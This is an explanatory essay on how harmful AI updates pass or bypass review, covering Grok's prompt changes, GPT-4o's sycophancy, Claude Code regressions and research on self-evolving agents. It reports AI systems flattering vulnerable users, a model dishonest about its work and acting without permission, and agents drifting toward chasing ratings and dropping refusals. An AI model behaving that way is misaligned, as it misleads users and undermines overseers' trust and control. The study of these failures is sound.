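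Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code in the system unexpectedly brought back instructions the company had marked as no longer for use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

xAI ran experiments to find which of Grok's instructions were responsible. One was to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". Others were to reflect the tone and context of the post, and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put engaging users ahead of its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

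The harm came from combining these sentences with the posts Grok was reading. None of the sentences is itself a request for antisemitism, so a reviewer who read only the instructions could have missed the problem. Testing Grok's reply to a hateful thread would have been much more likely to reveal it.

The explanation comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming old code rather than a recent decision. Imitation explains why Grok became abusive in abusive threads, but it fits less well with Engadget's report that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without prompting.

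If the account is right, xAI was negligent in much the same way as Knight, because it left retired material where an unrelated change could bring it back. The risk of a chatbot copying abuse from social media had been well known since Tay in 2016. xAI was also slow to respond. It says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the update, which went live at 11 p.m. the night before, ran for 16 hours, until 3 p.m., so it stayed live for at least three hours after xAI noticed.

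### Haste: the outages of November 2026

Maintainers can also cause failures by rushing fixes. In one week of November 2026, outages disrupted Microsoft's email service, US air traffic, several banks and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Many specialists blamed hurried security patches, updates that remove flaws attackers could use.

AI models have made software flaws much easier to find. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

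More patches can cause more outages even if engineers are as careful as before. If each patch independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking something important, 60 patches carry about a 6% chance of at least one breakdown, while 1,200 carry about a 70% chance. Engineers would also have less time to test each patch, which would raise the risk further.

Officials say that the outages were not cyberattacks. There is also public evidence about the causes of the two largest:

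- **Microsoft, 12 November.** Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden defect in Windows, in a configuration that only its email service used. The defect made servers unresponsive when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant, also suffered. The defect dated from a July update, as Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports.
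- **The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November.** The Transportation Secretary blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance, according to Boggs (2026), in *What caused the FAA ground stop?*. The head of the FAA later told Congress that a misconfigured router on a flawed fibre line had released a flood of messages, as Focal News' *FAA Chief* (2026) reports. Airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights.

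Neither account gives much support to the theory of hurried patches. Microsoft's defect had been present for about four months, so it resembles Knight's broken counter more than a patch rushed out that week. The defect would fit the theory only if Microsoft had hurried the July update. In its explanations, the FAA cited a router and a fibre line and mentioned no flaw found by AI.

The theory has more support for the banks and the NSA, although the evidence is mostly second-hand. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report in which three unnamed people said that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes had caused the outages. According to Forlini, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked both sets of outages to botched patches. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed a software bug in one of its own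 hardware systems (Slashdot, *JPMorgan Chase Glitch Disrupts Online Banking Across Major US Banks*, 2026), which neither confirms nor rules out a bad patch. The chief of the bank regulator called the outage an "isolated incident", but *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the agency still planned to investigate it.

On 17 November, Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, attributed the disruptions to companies patching "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). The next day he told a House committee that there was no indication the outages were related. These seemingly conflicting statements could both be true if several organisations, working separately under the same pressure, each mishandled a different patch.

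Specialists also disagree about whether hurried patching is a fault. Forlini quotes Amit Shah, head of InstaLILY AI, who calls the outages "a failure of implementation" because the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the outages part of a necessary phase. He compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than a collapse.

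Steinhauer's comparison works for dangerous flaws, but most flaws may not be that urgent. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and knew of 1,363 that attackers had used, or about 1.4%. It would probably be safe for companies to test many patches for longer, but they can't be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose, and attackers now have AI tools too. It may be reasonable to skip testing a patch when attackers are already using the flaw it fixes, but skipping tests for every patch looks careless.

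### Why people neglect maintenance

Good maintenance earns little credit because its main result is that problems don't occur. Sculley and colleagues urge teams to reward people for deleting features, reducing complexity and improving monitoring as much as for making a model more accurate. They also note that a team can work quickly for a long time while its technical debt grows, because the full effects appear only later. A manager who judges a team by its speed may therefore reward the habits that add to this debt.

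Pressure to save money also contributes to poor maintenance. John Cosgrove, who runs a security advisory firm, told Reuters in a report carried by The Straits Times that banks and others had built up a "technical deficit" by using AI to pursue short-term efficiency and cost cuts. His firm sells help with such problems, but his account is consistent with the Google engineers' experience.

A company can review its own safeguards and still miss the problem, as Knight did. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that mistake but did not check whether its systems could send erroneous orders in other ways. In its formal reviews, it mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so it did not find the ones that were missing.

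Unclear ownership makes neglect more likely. Sculley and colleagues warn that when one team maintains a model and another controls its inputs, the second team can change those inputs at any time. Redwood Research suspected a similar gap in ownership behind Anthropic's training errors.

Ownership can also lapse when people change jobs, although the evidence for this is weaker. Knight last used Power Peg nine years before the disaster, long enough for the people who understood it to have changed jobs, but the SEC order does not record whether they had. It does establish that the group responsible for the order program had no written procedures for developing or installing code, although other groups at Knight did. Knight also had no written protocol for unused code on its live servers, such as a rule requiring staff to retest old code after using it.

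## How do harmful updates get through review, or around it?

Knight Capital's order team had no written procedure for checking new code, but companies that do review their updates also release harmful ones. In 2025 and 2026, someone at xAI bypassed the company's review, OpenAI released an update despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic approved changes whose faults its tests did not detect.

### Bypassed: Grok, February and May 2025

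A system prompt is one of the easiest parts of an AI product to change because it is ordinary text and editing it requires no retraining. Yet one sentence in it can affect every answer the model gives.

In February 2025, a few days after xAI released its Grok 3 model, users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

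On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in unrelated conversations. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a user who asked about a picture of a dog and got a long reply about killings of white farmers. The replies continued for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

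xAI published a statement the next day, which VentureBeat reproduced. The company called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

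Outsiders can confirm what Grok wrote. Users kept screenshots, and journalists at CNBC and Gizmodo independently reproduced the behaviour, although X later appears to have deleted many of the replies. But xAI has not named the person responsible, published the exact wording of the change or explained how it got past review. When users asked, Grok generated replies blaming a "rogue employee", but these are not evidence, because a language model can generate a plausible but false account of its own instructions.

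The promises are also hard to check. xAI began publishing its prompts, but it did so by hand. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that when the company blamed particular instructions for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, one of them was missing from the published history. Even a complete archive wouldn't show every change, because a company can also steer a model by retraining it. The Decoder cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed.

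If Babuschkin's account is accurate, the employee in February meant to block those sources, so the failure was intentional on their part, in Scott and Yampolskiy's sense. xAI was negligent because it let one person change a live prompt used by the public, when requiring a second person's approval is an easy and familiar precaution.

The company was more clearly negligent in May, because it had seen almost the same thing happen three months earlier. Its promise to make sure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review" implies that they could until then. A server that blocks unapproved prompts, much like the hardware interlocks on the Therac-20, is a stronger safeguard than a rule that staff should ask for approval, because it doesn't depend on everyone following the rule.

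This judgment assumes that the change was unauthorised. The Decoder raises the possibility that xAI was steering Grok deliberately, since Musk had promoted similar claims about South Africa. If someone in authority ordered the change, the failure was intentional and better review would not have prevented it. The public evidence does not show whether this happened.

### Overruled: GPT-4o, April 2025

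On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

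Part of the cause was that OpenAI began using ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal in training. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concludes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

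OpenAI had several checks in place before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, but no test measured sycophancy |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
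| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm that a malicious user could do, as well as answers about subjects such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | A small share of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with other users' | Users liked it |

The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that measures approval. OpenAI also measured how often people came back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users were more likely to return daily to this version, which staff called HH.

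Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss sycophancy in HH.

OpenAI admits that it had to choose between good test results and the testers' subjective doubts, and that it made "the wrong call" when it launched. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake in the affair was that the company trusted automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had used the model.

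By Sunday 27 April, complaints had convinced OpenAI that the update was a failure. Engineers changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The version they restored, called GG, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

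Before this episode, OpenAI used its tests for faults such as deception mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a launch. Afterward, it promised to treat deception, unreliability, invented facts and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test results were good.

OpenAI has since cancelled at least one release because of a model's behaviour. In September 2026 it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes an OpenAI statement that the model "didn't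 quite meet the bar". The cancellation is good evidence that behaviour can now stop a launch, but weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do if every measurement looked good and a few testers felt only vaguely uneasy.

OpenAI was negligent in the GPT-4o failure. Its own guidelines prohibited sycophancy, a researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. A firm can't cancel a release over every complaint, because some tester will dislike almost any update, but OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days while staff worked out what felt wrong and measured it. If the three employees are right, some people at the company foresaw the problem, and the failure goes beyond Scott and Yampolskiy's definition of negligence.

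### Blind: Claude Code, March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become forgetful and careless. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The model's weights had not changed, and customers who connected their own software directly to Anthropic's models were unaffected.

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because its tests had indicated a slight loss of intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic notified users through a message in the program. Most people kept the new default, but many complained about the results, and Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April.

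Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each change to a program. Anthropic also stores a processed copy of recent conversations so that handling the next message takes less computation, and discards it after a period of inactivity. On 26 March, engineers released a change meant to save work when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn, keeping only the latest block.

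Suppose a programmer returns from lunch and asks Claude to finish a repair. Claude reads four files, decides that the fault is in the third and begins to edit it. By the next turn, the bug has deleted Claude's reasons for the edit but left the edit in the conversation, so Claude may read the same files again or undo its own work. The repeated deletions also made the stored copies useless, which is probably why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

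On 16 April, alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep Claude brief, limiting it to 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening a file) and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

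The change that erased the reasoning passed Anthropic's human and automated reviews, as well as several kinds of software test. Many staff were using a non-public version of Claude Code containing an experiment that made the bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

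A small loss of quality is also hard to distinguish from chance. On the invented 500-question test described earlier, a score typically varies by about 1.8 points, and the difference between two runs by about 2.5 points, so a 3-point drop on one such test could easily be due to chance.

The changes also overlapped:

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Erased reasoning | Instruction to be brief |
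|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

Engineers usually test a suspected change by checking whether complaints began when it was released and stopped when the company withdrew it, but that check would have failed here. Restoring high effort on 7 April did not help people whose sessions were losing their reasoning, and the lower default had never affected anyone who had chosen high effort themselves. The bug that removed the reasoning would not have affected anyone who never left a session idle for an hour. Anthropic therefore saw what looked like a broad, inconsistent decline and had trouble distinguishing it from ordinary variation in feedback.

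By then, users had found real evidence. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and concluded that Claude was reasoning less and editing code sooner instead of studying it first. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the symptoms she described fit the causes Anthropic later identified, although Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim. In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, to a user's detailed analysis. He pointed out that the program no longer saved the model's reasoning where users could see it, which could mislead anyone trying to measure it. He also defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users, a choice that Anthropic later called the wrong tradeoff.

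The three changes were not equally negligent. Anthropic knowingly lowered the default effort and told its users, so that change was more a misjudgment of what customers wanted than a lapse in review. Adding the instruction to be brief was mildly negligent, because Anthropic already knew that wordier answers made Opus 4.7 better at hard problems, and it ran the broader tests only after the complaints.

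The erased reasoning comes closer to an accident, given how many checks the code passed. But the change existed only to handle idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case" (an unusual combination of conditions). An obvious test was to simulate an hour's pause and then send several messages, although the display change might have hidden the bug from that test too.

Some users suspected that Anthropic had reduced quality on purpose to save computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company acknowledged its infrastructure was stretched but denied deliberately making its models worse. Two of the changes reduced the computing each task required, so cost may have influenced what engineers chose to work on, though that would not mean anyone intended the harm.

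### Why good changes can do harm together

OpenAI had tested many of the adjustments in its GPT-4o update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Anthropic says its instruction to be brief hurt quality when combined with other prompt changes. One change can use up part of a safety margin without visible harm, and the next can use up the rest.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a bad business plan, and the existing reward signal scores a frank answer 0.30 points higher than a flattering one (an invented figure). Engineers then propose three additions to the signal, each of which happens to favour flattery slightly.

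| Version | Lead of the frank answer over the flattering one |
|---|---|
| Existing reward signal | 0.30 |
| With points for thumbs-up ratings | 0.15 |
| With points for a warm tone | 0.20 |
| With points for mentioning what the user said earlier | 0.20 |
| With all three additions | −0.05 |

With any single addition, the frank answer still scores higher and training still favours it, but with all three, the flattering answer wins. A test that checks only which answer scores higher would pass each single-addition version. Engineers would have more warning if they measured how far the frank answer leads, because they could see the lead shrink.

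Testing the combined version helps only if the tests measure the problem. OpenAI tested its combined version but had no test for sycophancy. Testing combinations of changes also helps engineers find which ones caused a problem, but the work grows quickly, since ten changes make 45 pairs.

A reward can also affect behaviour outside the context where its designers applied it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Engineers eventually traced this to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but accounted for 66.7% of its uses of the word "goblin".

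During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI then found many examples of it in the training data for GPT-5.5, a later model whose training began before anyone had identified the cause. A reviewer who saw only the original proposal, to reward playful answers in a playful setting, would have had little reason to object.

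### The arithmetic of rare faults

Some faults escape a test because too few people take part in it. If a fault affects a proportion p of users, and a company tests an update on n randomly chosen users, the chance that none of them meets the fault is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 user in 1,000, a test on 1,000 users has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of missing it. The company needs to test about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The last column below uses the 2025 figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users from OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

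| Users affected | Chance that a test on 1,000 users misses the fault | Users needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Users affected out of 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 | 5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 29,956 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 3 million | 500 |

These figures assume someone would recognise the fault on sight. In an A/B test, staff usually look at averages instead. Suppose users normally give a thumbs-down to 3% of answers and a fault raises this to 3.1%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the company would need about 460,000 rated answers from each version to detect the increase. If the update pleases most people, the average may improve while a few are badly harmed.

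Real figures can be this small. After August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people by Hill and Valentino-DeVries's calculation. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. But there is about a 50% chance that a random test group of 1,000 users would include no one with these signs, so the test could not reliably show how a new version treats such people.

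The limits of small tests do not excuse the GPT-4o launch. The flattery was common enough that users complained right away, and the people in the A/B test had encountered it and liked it. A small test could have missed only the rare conversations in which flattery did serious harm.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that partly avoids the need for huge tests. It estimates how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, even if the question has not yet produced one, then extrapolates from the ten riskiest questions to larger sets. The method relies on a pattern in the worst cases. If p is the probability of a bad answer to the riskiest question in a set, −ln(p) tends to shrink by about the same factor each time the set becomes ten times larger.

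For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If p is that chance, −ln(p) has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A fault that the company never saw in testing would then probably appear in use.

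Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the risk of misuse in 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts, from an experiment that used 30% of 7,725 questions to predict the risk in the other 70%. To use either method, a company needs test questions that resemble real ones and must already know which behaviour to look for. Neither method would have helped OpenAI notice sycophancy while the company had no measure of it.

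### Is a quick rollback reasonable care?

Companies can reply that no practical test finds everything, so a careful developer releases an update, watches it closely and withdraws it if something goes wrong. Babuschkin took this view of the February incident at xAI. Users could read the prompt and found the bad line, the company removed it, and in his opinion "the system is working as it should". OpenAI similarly argues that real-world use helps it find subtle problems that its evaluations miss.

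The reply is convincing for very rare faults. It is unfair to call a company negligent for not testing an update on 3 million people before release. Monitoring and rollback are then the main protection, and a staged release makes relying on them much safer. If a company first releases an update to 1% of its 500 million users, a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 reaches about 5,000 people instead of 500,000, which is still more than enough cases to detect the fault if someone is monitoring for it.

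The reply is weaker when a simple check before release would have caught the fault, as a second person's approval probably would have at xAI. Whether a fix is fast enough also depends on how quickly the harm builds up, and Knight Capital's losses built up in less than an hour. OpenAI reversed its update within days, but a rollback can't undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed. The company now faces wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT.

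OpenAI also expanded the release from its small test group to everyone in about two days, which left little time to learn from the early users. It then restored a version with a milder form of the same fault. Anthropic took longer to undo its changes. The lower effort setting lasted 34 days and the erasure of reasoning lasted 15, and the company had been investigating complaints since early March. The instruction to be brief lasted only four days, which better matches the care the companies describe.

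In each of these cases, users did much of the work of finding the fault. xAI's users could do this in February because they could read the system prompt, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not publish the system prompts of their leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). A company that relies on its customers to find faults needs to tell them what has changed and take their complaints seriously. Because OpenAI expected the changes in its April update to be subtle, it did not announce them properly. Anthropic at first implied that its users were largely to blame, according to Nolan. This probably discouraged the reports it needed.

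## What can happen when an AI system modifies itself without supervision?

Change review works only if someone proposes a change that someone else can check. At xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, a person could have stopped each harmful update before it went out. When a system modifies itself, people may not get that chance. The system can pass every test before release and behave differently a month later, even though no engineer has changed it.

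*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent "self-evolving" if some kind of feedback steers its changes, the changes last from one session to the next, and the agent makes them without asking a person to approve each one. An assistant that only saves every conversation fails the first condition, but it still modifies itself in the broader sense used here, because the saved conversations can change how it behaves.

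### What can change after approval

| What changes | Example | What a reviewer would have to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through continued training | A programming model learns from users' reactions to its suggestions | The new training data, the reward signal and the new version's behaviour, since nobody can read the change from the weights themselves |
| Stored memories | An office assistant keeps a note of each request | The notes, the rule that selects which notes the model sees, and the model's behaviour with those notes in front of it |
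| Instructions and tools | An agent adds "always include the full record" to its own instructions, or saves a script to use again | The new text or script, and the later tasks in which the agent might apply it |
| The system's own code | An agent rewrites the program it uses to edit files | The changed lines, the tests, and whether the change affected the tests or the agent's permissions |

An operator can delete a bad note or restore an old instruction. Weights are harder to repair because, as Lin and colleagues point out, nobody can precisely reverse a change to them. The operator can go back to a saved copy, but then loses everything the model has learned since.

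Memory is also hard to review because each user's agent stores different notes. An assistant with a million users may exist in a million versions, and reading the notes to check them would invade people's privacy.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that operators have to check safety both when a system adopts a change and when it reuses what it has stored. A script that was harmless in the task it was written for may be dangerous in another.

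### Approving version 0 and using version n

A reviewer approves version 0 of a system, but users get version n, the result of n later changes. The approval is evidence about version n only if those changes preserved whatever the reviewer checked.

Testing each change is not enough to ensure this. Suppose a system has a safety score, such as the share of dangerous requests it refuses, and an update passes if it lowers the score by no more than 1% relative to the version before it. After n updates, the score can be as low as

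Sₙ = S₀ × 0.99ⁿ

Here S₀ is the score of the approved version. Even if every update passes, the score can fall to about 90% of S₀ after ten updates, about 60% after fifty and about 37% after a hundred.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own instructions and procedures. A fixed program tests each edit and rejects it if scores fall by more than 0.03 or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much as the current one. Because each edit is compared only with the current version, small losses can add up. In the worst case, ten edits could take a score from 0.90 to 0.60, and five could make the agent 7.6 times as expensive. The program holds an edit for human review if it raises scores by more than 0.3, but a series of small losses would not trigger that review. A stricter limit would help only a little, because test scores vary by chance and a rule that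 allowed no decline would reject many good updates.

Comparing each new version with version 0, as well as with the version before it, would solve much of this problem. If every version must score at least 95% of the original, a system that loses 1% at each step passes after the fifth step (0.99⁵ is 0.951) and fails after the sixth (0.941). The total loss is also easier to distinguish from chance than the loss from any single step.

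The worst case assumes that every update does harm. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the score by 1%, fifty updates would typically move it by only about 7% in either direction. A steady decline requires a consistent bias toward harm, which selection for task performance can create if caution sometimes lowers performance.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), models from three families refused 96–99% of harmful requests at first, but only 70–75% after 500 steps of self-improvement. The average relative loss was about 0.06% per step, too small for any practical test to detect. The refusal rate fell fastest in the first 200 steps and then levelled off, so a forecast that assumed a constant rate of decline would be wrong for these models. The levelling off also gives little support to the paper's prediction that longer runs would do more damage.

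### Tay, 2016

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, the chatbot talked with Twitter users and used their responses to refine its model of conversation. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a line from its website, "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours.

Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised that Friday for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Lee said Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. By this account, Microsoft had failed to foresee that people would try to corrupt the bot.

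Microsoft ran user studies and stress tests on Tay before the public began teaching it. These tests could show how the original version responded to abuse, but not how it would change after a day of abuse. Learning may not explain every offensive post, however, because a bot can repeat a user's comment without learning from it.

### The misevolution experiments

Tay learned from hostile users. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked whether ordinary self-improvement could also make agents unsafe, an outcome they call misevolution. They tested changes to agents' weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows).

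Some of the models updated their weights by writing their own programming exercises and training on the solutions. All of them gave fewer safe answers afterwards, even when the exercises contained nothing harmful. The researchers repeated the training on two models for 200 steps, tested them every 10 steps and found a gradual decline in safety. Another model, which operated a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites after it learned from its own failures. Its rate of unsafe actions on one test rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, according to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

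**Memory.** A programming agent worked through a set of software repairs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. With these notes available, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code. The comparison was with an agent that had no notes, so part of the effect may come from the amount of added text rather than its content.

A search program spent 20 rounds looking for the best workflow for programming tasks. It settled on the seemingly harmless one of writing three answers and picking one. But the picking step favored detailed answers, and working malicious code is more detailed than a harmless imitation. The agent's measured refusal rate was 5.6%, close to what a simple calculation predicts. If each draft has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the picking step always picks an answer over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three drafts are refusals. The chance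 of that is 0.363³, or 4.8%.

They also tried adding a sentence or two of warning to the agents' instructions, such as telling the agent to treat memories as references only. The warnings recovered only part of the loss:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With a warning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
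| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of a pair, an agent might write a tool to unpack archive files, and in the second it might use that tool on an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. This figure does not measure how much of the danger came from reusing tools, since an agent that wrote a new tool each time might make the same mistakes.

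Shao and colleagues also found that memory can lead an agent to repeat what earned good ratings in the past, even against the interests of the user or the business. For example, one medical agent suggested deep breathing to a person who had been shot. The researchers wrote 40 short histories of past cases, with ratings, and then gave agents a new case. Leading models chose the highly rated behavior over those interests in more than 60% of cases, while no model did so without the histories.

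In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with success. By round 60 its safety score had fallen sharply. Each check used only ten test questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the agent's logs support this explanation. An operator who checked the agent only every hundred rounds would not have seen the drop until round 100.

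### Harm from harmless memories

The histories in those cases were written to mislead. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether routine memories do harm simply by accumulating.

The researchers first ran an email assistant on a real mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, covering the months before it collapsed. The assistant made more mistakes over time, but so did an assistant without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. To separate the effect of memory from the effect of the changing emails, the researchers built up an agent's memory from a fixed number of past interactions, froze it and asked the same 40 questions at each stage. They counted a violation only if the agent without memory answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

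Violations usually rose as memory grew, and the rate depended heavily on how the memory was designed. On invented medical and university records, designs that searched widely through old material had violation rates of about 30–50%, while a design that kept only recent material stayed at about 10–20%. Summarising old material created a separate risk. In one case, an agent had seen two emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 and stored them as a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000, which neither email had mentioned.

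The researchers also tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works inside a user's computer, and a similar system called SecLaw. Each agent had saved a note describing a routine job that would expose passwords if done carelessly. The researchers kept the note the same but surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of ordinary, unrelated conversation. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed the passwords more often as the surrounding text grew, and none ever pointed out the danger. Both parts of the study used situations chosen because they can go wrong, so the rates don't show how often memory causes harm in everyday use.

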